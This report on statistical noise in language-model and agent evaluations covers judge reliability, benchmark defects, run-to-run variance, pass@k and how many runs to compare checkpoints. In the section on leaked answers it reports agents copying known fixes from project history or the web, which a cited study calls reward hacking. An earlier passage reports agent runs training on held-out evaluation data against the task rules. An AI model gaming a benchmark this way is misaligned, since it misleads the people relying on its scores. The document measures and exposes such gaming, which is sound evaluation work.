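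Lin then removed parts of the grading instructions for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability (the share of score variance that reflects real differences between answers) fell from 0.888 to 0.628, and the average score rose by about 7% of full marks.

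Breaking a grade into specific yes-or-no items can also produce very stable results. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a judge graded 556 such items three times on the same saved work and gave 553 of them the same label each time. But agreement on individual items doesn't guarantee a stable final grade. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, had two judges grade the same 52 submissions four times:

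| Share with the same result in all four gradings | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual items about the research task | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Individual items about research integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Overall grade of the submission | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on the items but much less consistent on the grades. A submission has to pass every item at a given level, so one changed item can change the grade. If a submission needs to pass 20 items, and each has an independent 1% chance of switching from pass to fail, the submission has an 18% chance of failing. A change matters less if the submission has already failed other items, and the researchers suspect this was more often true of GPT-6 Astra's changes. They use GPT-6 Astra as the main judge and take the majority result of four gradings.

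### A consistent judge can still be biased

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models and found two that were very consistent but strongly preferred answers in one position. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. If a team always put the new checkpoint's answer in that position, every repeat would show the same false advantage.

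A reliability score can be perfect for a similar reason. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge gave 20 responses exactly the same scores in two gradings. The reliability was therefore 1.000, and it would have been 1.000 however bad the judge was. The researchers then graded 210 responses with three wordings of the instructions, which tests whether the scores depend on arbitrary wording.

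Changing the judge can move scores far more than repeating the grading. In Ayyagari's study, the four judges graded identical MT-Bench answers on a 10-point scale, and their average scores ranged from 7.64 to 9.58. If one judge is simply stricter than another, using the same judge for both checkpoints removes most of the problem. A judge that favours a particular style or model is harder to correct for. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, used five models as both contestants and judges on MT-Bench. Qwen 2.5 7B rated itself joint first, but the panel put it last. *CyclicJudge* recommends rotating the judges across questions, which balances their average strictness with the same number of gradings as using one judge, but can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

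### How to separate generation noise from grader noise

If an evaluator generates one response and grades it once, a change in the score on the next run could come from either the response or the grading. The evaluator can separate the two by generating several responses to the same question and grading each one several times. Suppose the old checkpoint answers one question four times, and a judge grades each response enough times to give a reliable pass rate, q.

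| Response | Pass rate, q | Grader variance, q(1 − q) | Squared distance from the mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The judge always gives responses 1 and 4 the same verdict, so they add no grader noise. It sometimes changes its verdict on responses 2 and 3. *RAR^2* (2026), a paper on using judges' verdicts to train models, gives the formula for combining the two sources:

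total variance = variance of the pass rates + average of q(1 − q)

The total variance here is 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.25. About two-thirds of it comes from differences between the responses, and one-third from the judge.

If all 200 questions in the toy benchmark behaved like this, regrading one saved set of responses would give scores with a standard deviation of √(0.08 / 200), or 2.0 points. Complete re-runs, with new responses and new grades, would give √(0.25 / 200), or 3.5 points. Because variances add, the standard deviation due to generation is √(3.5² − 2.0²), or about 2.9 points. A team can estimate the split between grading and generation by running the whole benchmark several times and regrading one run several times.

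The split helps a team decide whether to regrade existing responses or generate new ones. With four gradings per question, grading one response four times reduces the variance per question from 0.25 to 0.19, because only the grader's part shrinks. Grading four separate responses once each reduces it to about 0.06. New responses are the better choice if they take little time and money to generate, but when an agent needs several hours for each one, regrading may be the only practical option.

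With only a few gradings per response, the measured pass rates contain some grader noise, which makes the responses look more different than they are. Subtracting the grader variance divided by the number of gradings corrects for this. *RAR^2* warns that these estimates are unstable for small groups of responses, so it is safer to average them over the whole benchmark. *Skewed Score* (2025) offers a more detailed statistical model, which can also show whether a grader is unusually harsh on particular questions.

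### Defective questions and tests

If the answer key lists B but the correct answer is C, a checkpoint that learns the correct answer loses a point in every run. A better judge might not help, because Lin's judges relied heavily on the official answers and would probably have followed a wrong one.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* shows how common such defects can be. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to make changes to real software projects and checks the results with automated tests. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, with five reviewing each flagged task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. The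 true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The defects can raise or lower scores. Some tests reject working code for not matching a detail the prompt never mentioned, and some prompts leave out requirements or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those solutions may be good, but passing a broken task doesn't show that they are.

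With frozen outputs, a team can correct some of these defects without running the checkpoints again. It can leave out the broken tasks, or run both checkpoints' saved code against repaired tests, and see whether the new checkpoint is still ahead. If the prompt was misleading, the team has to correct it and run both checkpoints again, because the saved code was written for the misleading prompt.

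## How much do agent evaluations vary between identical runs?

An agent evaluation gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a software project. A program called a scaffold supplies instructions and tools, and runs a loop. In each step, the model writes some reasoning and a command, and the scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the context. The model then uses the longer context to choose the next command. When the model stops or reaches a limit, a grader checks the result, often by running tests on the finished code.

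Decoding settings control only the text the model writes. The rest of the context comes from the environment, which can respond differently to the same command. A web search may return different pages, a download may fail, the computer may run out of memory, or a program may run slightly slower and exceed a time limit. A flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, may send the agent looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Any of these differences can change the agent's next command and everything after it. Batching effects add further differences in the model's own text.

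Long tasks leave more room for such events. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, and the median run took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model. If each step had a 1% chance of the environment behaving differently, 28% of 33-step runs and 81% of 166-step runs would be affected. Agents often recover from a failed command, so these are not failure rates, but the rest of the run may differ.

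### 60,000 attempts at 500 tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one recommended for the model. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

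The table shows the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
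| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs in each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6, for example, scored 21.4% in one run and 26.4% in another. Most pairs of runs are closer, differing by about 1.7 points on average at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points. But if a team ran two equally good checkpoints once each, the newer one would appear to gain two points or more about 17% of the time.

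The choice of scaffold affected Devstral-2's score far more than chance did. The model solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. The scaffolds differ in several ways, including a limit of 500 tool calls in one and 100 in the other, so the study doesn't show which difference caused the gap. The old checkpoint needs to be run again when the scaffold changes, just as it does after an engine upgrade.

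### Temperature can reverse a comparison

Temperature zero did not make the agents repeatable. The standard deviation was higher at temperature zero for four of the six model-scaffold pairs, and the same for the other two. Ten runs are too few to show that temperature zero makes scores noisier, but the results show no sign that it makes them steadier.

Setting the temperature to zero did lower one model's average score. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 barely changed. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The two models' temperatures also fell by different amounts, from 1 for DeepSWE-preview and from only 0.2 for Devstral-2.

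Because DeepSWE-preview is a further-trained version of Qwen3-32B, we can use the same figures to compare an old and a new checkpoint. On R2E-Gym, the new checkpoint scores 10.5 points higher at the recommended temperatures but 3.1 points lower at temperature zero. Both differences are several times larger than the uncertainty in the ten-run averages, so more runs would probably confirm them. Someone who chose temperature zero to reduce noise would conclude that the training had made the agent worse, although users who followed the recommended settings would see a large improvement.

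### The first difference comes early

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position was the 5th token after the shared prompt at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th at temperature 0.6 and the 32nd at temperature 0. All four positions fall within roughly the first 1% of a run's full record.

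In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class called Paginator in Django, a Python web framework. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run guessed which file contained the class and searched only that file, while the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

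The split in this example happened before the model used any tool, so the environment can't have caused it. Batch-invariant inference could prevent this kind of early split on a team's own server, but the runs could still separate later if a tool returned a different output.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score can't distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves every task half the time. Two other measures can. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

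pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. That agent has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

For two invented agents on a 200-task benchmark, the measures look like this:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Standard deviation of the score |
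|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 100 tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Solves each task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% | 3.5 points |

The probability p is unknown, so evaluators estimate both measures from repeated runs. Suppose an agent solves a task in seven of ten runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of those runs. All three runs succeeded in 35 of these choices, which gives an estimated pass^3 of 29%, and at least one succeeded in 119, which gives an estimated pass@3 of 99%. The evaluator repeats this for each task and averages the results.

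Applying the formulas to the overall average instead would give badly wrong estimates. DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 on R2E-Gym was 34.4%. If it had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass^5 would be 0.5% and its pass@5 would be 88%. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%, because the model solves some tasks reliably and others almost never. Devstral-2 on nano-agent showed a similar pattern, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass^5 of 49.1% and a pass@5 of 76.2%.

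These estimates also assume that one attempt can't affect another. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business tasks such as refunds and booking changes, and reset the database before every attempt. Without the reset, an agent might find that an earlier attempt had already issued the refund.

In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), researchers ran each model eight times:

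| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 82% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are tied on a single attempt. Over repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solves more tasks at least once, which is useful if someone can check the results and try again. GPT-5.6 Sol solves more tasks every time, which matters more if the agent works unsupervised. A new checkpoint may likewise be more reliable than the old one even if its average score is the same.

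### More memory, higher scores

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described how computing resources alone can change an agent's score. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical command-line tasks for agents, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and infrastructure errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail.

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Container software has two memory settings, the amount it guarantees and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommended, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a system that allowed temporary overuse.

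Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the recommended amount to three times as much | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From three times the recommended amount to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
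| From the recommended amount to no limit | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if resources had no effect. The extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented spurious crashes. The score hardly changed because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution.

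Beyond that level, the success rate rose more than twice as much as the error rate fell, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra resources let agents succeed with methods that had been impossible before. For example, one task is to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large Python libraries, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

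A tight memory limit, like a tight token limit, can favour one checkpoint in every run. If training has made the new checkpoint more likely to install large libraries, for example, it may run out of memory more often. Running both checkpoints at two memory limits would reveal this effect. Anthropic recommends specifying both the guaranteed memory and the limit above which the container is killed, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

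The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. When Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points. The company also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because its model service was slower at busy times, but it didn't measure this. It advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups are known to match.

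Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach, and fixed 19 tasks that were flaky or badly specified. Under the new version numbering, evaluators have to rerun the agents when the first number changes, can regrade saved work when the second changes, and can keep old scores when the third changes.

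Evaluators also need a rule for attempts that end abnormally. Vrdoljak and colleagues replaced attempts that failed because of infrastructure, as well as those that reached the step or token limit. The attempts that reached a limit included 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. Replacing an attempt after a server crash is reasonable, but an agent may reach a limit because it works inefficiently, and replacing those attempts can hide a real weakness. A team comparing checkpoints should set the rule in advance and report how many attempts it replaced for each checkpoint.

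### Do stronger models vary less?

Repeated runs of newer models show much more variation on individual tasks than in the average score. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed the formal checks in all five runs on 15 cases and failed them in all five on one case. Results on the other 16 changed between runs, but the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

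Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on their 100 tasks, with partial credit for incomplete solutions:

| Model | Average score | Typical standard deviation on one task | 95% interval for re-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 13.6 points | ±1.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 7.3 points | ±1.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 16.9 points | ±0.4 points |

Claude Fable 5.1's scores vary the most on individual tasks, but its average score varies the least. Averaging over tasks explains much of this difference, but perhaps not all of it. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 16.9 points on each of 100 tasks gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for the average of a complete run. The ±0.4 interval implies a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points, so the averages of these five runs may be unusually close by chance.

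Some benchmarks suggest that stronger models are more consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks involving chains of software requests. The strongest models lost 1.8 to 3.8 points when the requirement rose from one success to five out of five, while GPT-5 mini lost 14.6 and GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times and found that Claude Opus 5 fell from a pass@1 of 66.5% to a pass^20 of 47.5%, while the open-weight model Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%.

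By contrast, in *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, the two leading agents varied more than two cheaper ones. The average variance between attempts at the same problem was 0.125 for the leading pair and 0.054 for the cheaper pair. Across three runs on the same 20 problems, the GPT agent solved 11, 13 and 13, and the Claude agent solved 9, 8 and 12.

The success rate explains part of the disagreement. As with a judge's verdicts, the variance of a pass-or-fail attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is highest when p is 50%. A stronger model therefore tends to vary less than a weaker one on a benchmark it has nearly mastered, and more on a benchmark where the weaker one fails almost everything. For example, in *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark of improvements to working code, an agent based on GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 in all five runs.

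*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on a general-assistant benchmark and a customer-service benchmark. Each model ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the service allowed it. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs can differ more. The consistency measure also gives a full score to a model that always fails, so some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks on every run.

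A model's consistency also depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra varied less than Claude Opus 5.5 on the 100 programming tasks, but in *FinancialAuditBench* it lost more of its successes over repeated attempts than Claude Opus 5.5 did. An identity control on one benchmark therefore can't show how consistent a checkpoint will be on another.

### One task, 52 runs

Many companies care about one particular job, so they can't average over hundreds of tasks to reduce the noise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They scored each finished program on a million flights the agents had never seen, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715.

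They ran six combinations of scaffold and model 52 times each. The averages of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095, which was less than the typical standard deviation within one combination, 0.0107. They then replaced the model GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3. Over about 150 valid runs of each, the larger model was clearly better, by 0.0091. But if they had compared only one run of each, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time. The gain also depended on the scaffold, ranging from 0.0055 in OpenCode to 0.0152 in pi.

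Ten of the 312 runs in the first experiment broke the task's rules, either by training on data reserved for evaluation or by using information from the whole batch of flights the program was scoring. These ten included the seven highest scores, so a team that reported only its best run would have reported one that broke the rules. Removing the ten runs lowered the best result from 0.829 to 0.770 but barely changed the differences between the averages.

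### Stable scores can include leaked answers

An agent may be able to find a task's answer in its environment. Many coding benchmarks use bugs that developers have since fixed, so the solution may be on the web or in the project's version history. If the agent finds it in every run, the score will be stable but too high.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain investigated this at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. An AI auditor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding the known fix. Jain then removed the project history and blocked internet access except for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.8's drop was much smaller than the share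 of copied solutions, so it could probably solve many of those tasks without the known fix.

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so the leak also distorted comparisons between models. Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, show by how much:

| Model at maximum effort | Open environment | Restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% |
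| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| Difference | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |

More than half of the newer model's apparent lead disappeared when the agents lost access to the web and the project history. Some of that drop may have occurred because the agents also lost legitimate help, such as online documentation. Jain recommends reading records of the agents' actions to find copied solutions, and restricting access when a benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can solve the problem itself.

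## How should two checkpoints be compared, and how many runs are needed?

Jain ran both Claude models in both environments, which showed how much of the newer model's lead disappeared when the models couldn't access the known fixes. The same design helps whenever two things change at once. Suppose a team trains a new checkpoint and upgrades its evaluation harness in the same month. The old checkpoint scored 61.0% on the old harness, and the new one scores 64.5% on the new harness. The 3.5-point gain could come from the checkpoint, the harness or both.

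### Run all four combinations

The team can separate the two effects by running the two missing combinations. The scores here are invented, and for now we can treat them as averages of many runs.

| | Old harness | New harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 61.0% | 63.5% | +2.5 points |
| New checkpoint | 62.0% | 64.5% | +2.5 points |
| Effect of the checkpoint | +1.0 point | +1.0 point | |

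The new checkpoint scores 1.0 point higher on either harness, and the new harness adds 2.5 points to either checkpoint's score. The model therefore accounts for only 1.0 point of the total gain of 3.5.

The effects don't always simply add. Suppose the new checkpoint had scored 67.0% on the new harness. Its advantage would be 1.0 point on the old harness and 3.5 points on the new one. The 2.5-point difference between these advantages is called the interaction, and it means that the new checkpoint's advantage depends on the harness.

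When there is an interaction, the credit each change gets depends on which one is counted first. If the team counts the harness upgrade first, the harness contributes 2.5 of the 6.0 points and the checkpoint 3.5. If it counts the checkpoint first, the checkpoint contributes 1.0 and the harness 5.0. *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026) deals with the same problem for two changes to software that predicts the properties of molecules. Since neither order is more correct, the paper averages the two results, which here gives 2.25 points for the checkpoint and 3.75 for the harness. It calls one change the larger contributor in either order only if the gap between the averages is bigger than the interaction. Here the gap is 1.5 points and the interaction is 2.5, so the harness can't be called the larger contributor in either order. A team that is about to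 retire the old harness may not need the average, because only the checkpoint's 3.5-point advantage on the new harness will matter.

Large interactions between model and scaffold do occur with agents. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares several scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. Switching off a Qwen model's thinking mode lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. Across seven models, no scaffold led on average, and the scaffold with the largest deficit on one model had the largest lead on another.

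Averages can also hide an interaction between scaffold and task type. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared companies' own scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 tasks and found no clear average advantage for either. But with Claude Opus 4.8, which scaffold did better depended on the type of work. The estimated interaction was 33 points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 57.

The interval is wide partly because an interaction combines four noisy results. If each of the four scores comes from one run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the averaged checkpoint effect also has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the interaction has one of 3.0. An interaction of 2.5 points could easily be chance. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that nobody can separate an interaction from leftover noise without repeated trials. *MedicalHarness* (2026) therefore repeats every pairing of model and scaffold with several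 seeds and splits each score into five parts:

score of one run = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + deviation of that run

The last part comes from identity controls, which are reruns of the same configuration. *What Does a Harness Buy?* says that they take the fewest resources of any available control and that most comparisons leave them out.

### Alternate between the checkpoints

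If a team runs the old checkpoint on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a difference in their scores could come from something else that changed between the two days. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) compared versions of an agent that were run at least a day apart, using a hosted model with no fixed version number. It matched the results task by task, but acknowledges that matching can't remove the effect of a change in the service that affected a whole batch of runs. It suggests repeating the versions in the same period and in reverse order.

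In the runs that continued past midnight, the new date in the prompt changed many replies. A date change can also affect whether answers are marked right or wrong. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) moved the date in the system prompt forward by one day and counted how many answers changed between right and wrong. Across 24 test conditions, the median was 4.3% and the highest was 22.9%. Changing the batch size had about the same effect, with a median of 4.2%.

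Alternating the runs keeps a gradual change from favouring one checkpoint. Suppose scores rise by 0.5 points from each run to the next because a hosted service is getting less busy. If the team runs old, old, new, new, the new checkpoint gets a false advantage of one point. If it runs old, new, new, old, the advantage disappears because both checkpoints' runs have the same average position in the sequence. This order cancels only a steady drift. For sudden changes, the team can use several short blocks, each running both checkpoints in random order.

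### What to record

Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* has a detailed template for recording a run. A shorter version, with additions for agents, would contain the following:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model and data | Revision or hash of the weights and tokenizer, chat template, benchmark version, question IDs, exact prompts |
| Software and hardware | Versions of the harness, engine and GPU driver; type and number of GPUs |
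| Computation | Number format, attention backend, cache state, batch limits |
| Decoding | Temperature and other sampling settings, seed, token limit, stop strings, reasoning effort |
| Scoring | Version of the extractor or judge, treatment of missing answers, method of averaging |
| Agents | Scaffold version, tools, time and memory limits, rule for replacing failed attempts |
| Results | Start time, every raw reply, and the mark for every question in every run |

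Verma recommends creating the record before the run starts, since a record written afterwards can omit the setting that changed the score. Verma also advises rejecting any record that identifies a model by a movable label such as "main", which may later point to different weights. The scores for individual questions are essential because the paired statistics described below can't be calculated from the two checkpoints' average scores alone.

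How much a team has to hold fixed depends on what it means by "reproducible". Verma separates three standards:

| Standard | What has to match | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Identical tokens | Every token of every reply | Tracing a bug, or an audit |
| Stable task results | The task scores, within a tolerance chosen in advance | Approving a change to a live system |
| Stable statistics | Averages over repeated runs, within a stated range | Research claims |

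Reproducing identical tokens is the most demanding standard. The record must also include the order of the requests, the batches they ran in and the initial contents of the cache, and even then an exact match isn't guaranteed. Switching off CUDA graphs, which people do for this purpose, reduced throughput by 38% in one of Verma's tests. A new checkpoint will produce different tokens from the old one, so comparing them requires stable statistics.

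### Two sources of uncertainty in one score

Wang divides the uncertainty in a score with the law of total variance, the same rule that separated generation noise from grader noise:

total variance = data variance + re-run variance

Suppose a checkpoint has probability p of answering a particular question correctly. The data variance measures how much p differs from question to question. The re-run variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions.

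If a benchmark has N questions and the team runs it K times, the standard error of the average score is

standard error = √[(data variance + re-run variance / K) / N]

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the value the team wants to know. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. Adding questions shrinks both parts of the formula, but adding runs shrinks only the second.

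Miller considers a case where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the data variance is 1/12 and the re-run variance is 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with one token, with the same evenly spread probabilities of being correct. At temperature zero, every p above 50% becomes 100% and every p below 50% becomes zero. The re-run variance disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single run at the original temperature, and averaging re-runs can no longer reduce any of it. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Re-run noise was larger than data noise at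 a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

### Compare the checkpoints question by question

Two checkpoints of one model usually find the same questions hard. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap between them changes much less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each question first and then averaging the differences. With K runs of each checkpoint, the standard error of the gap is

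√[(data variance of the differences + old re-run variance / K + new re-run variance / K) / N]

Pairing reduces only the data variance. The two checkpoints' random draws are independent, so their re-run variances still add up.

With one run of each checkpoint, the team can calculate the standard error directly from the marks. In the toy example from the start of this report, the score on 200 questions rose from 70% to 72%. Suppose 14 answers went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. The standard error of the gap is

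√[14 + 10 − (14 − 10)² / 200] / 200 = 2.4 points

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score, here about 0.8. By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which corresponds to a p-value under 0.05. Someone who had only the two averages would get a standard error of 4.5 points and a z-score of 0.4. Pairing nearly halves the uncertainty here, but the gain is still well within what chance could produce.

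Wang measured these components for many pairs of models and found that re-run noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from re-running. Pairing and averaging therefore work best together. Wang illustrates this with figures for HumanEval, assuming models that solve about half of its 164 tasks.

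| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run each | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging runs can help more when the models are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting checkpoint, and the data standard error was about a sixth of the re-run standard error. Averaging 36 runs would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run size.

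The pattern has exceptions, such as the low-temperature runs on CRUXEval, so a team should measure both components on its own benchmark. With only a few runs, each question's average still contains some re-run noise, which makes the data variance look too large unless the team subtracts it. When Wang tested the estimates with five answers per question on MATH500, omitting this correction produced errors of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

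Published results often give only one score per model. For these, Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error of the gap between two models with similar scores is roughly √[p(1 − p) / N], where p is now the overall accuracy. With 500 questions and 50% accuracy, that is 2.2 points, so a published two-point gap between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

### How many runs?

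Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and repeated runs of either checkpoint have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the SWE-bench Verified experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. If the checkpoints are equally good, 95% of such gaps will fall within about 4.2 points of zero, so a two-point gain between single runs could easily be noise.

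To choose the number of runs, a team has to decide how small a gain it wants to detect and how often it is willing to miss one. Power is the probability that a test will find a real gain of a given size. The usual target is 80%. Bjarnason and colleagues give this formula for the number of runs of each checkpoint:

runs = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / gain]²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a gain of two points, the result is 8.8, so the team needs nine runs of each checkpoint. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs.

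| Gain to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs each | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers depend heavily on the standard deviation, which a short pilot measures poorly. If five runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7. Over that range, the formula gives between 6 and 128 runs for a two-point gain.

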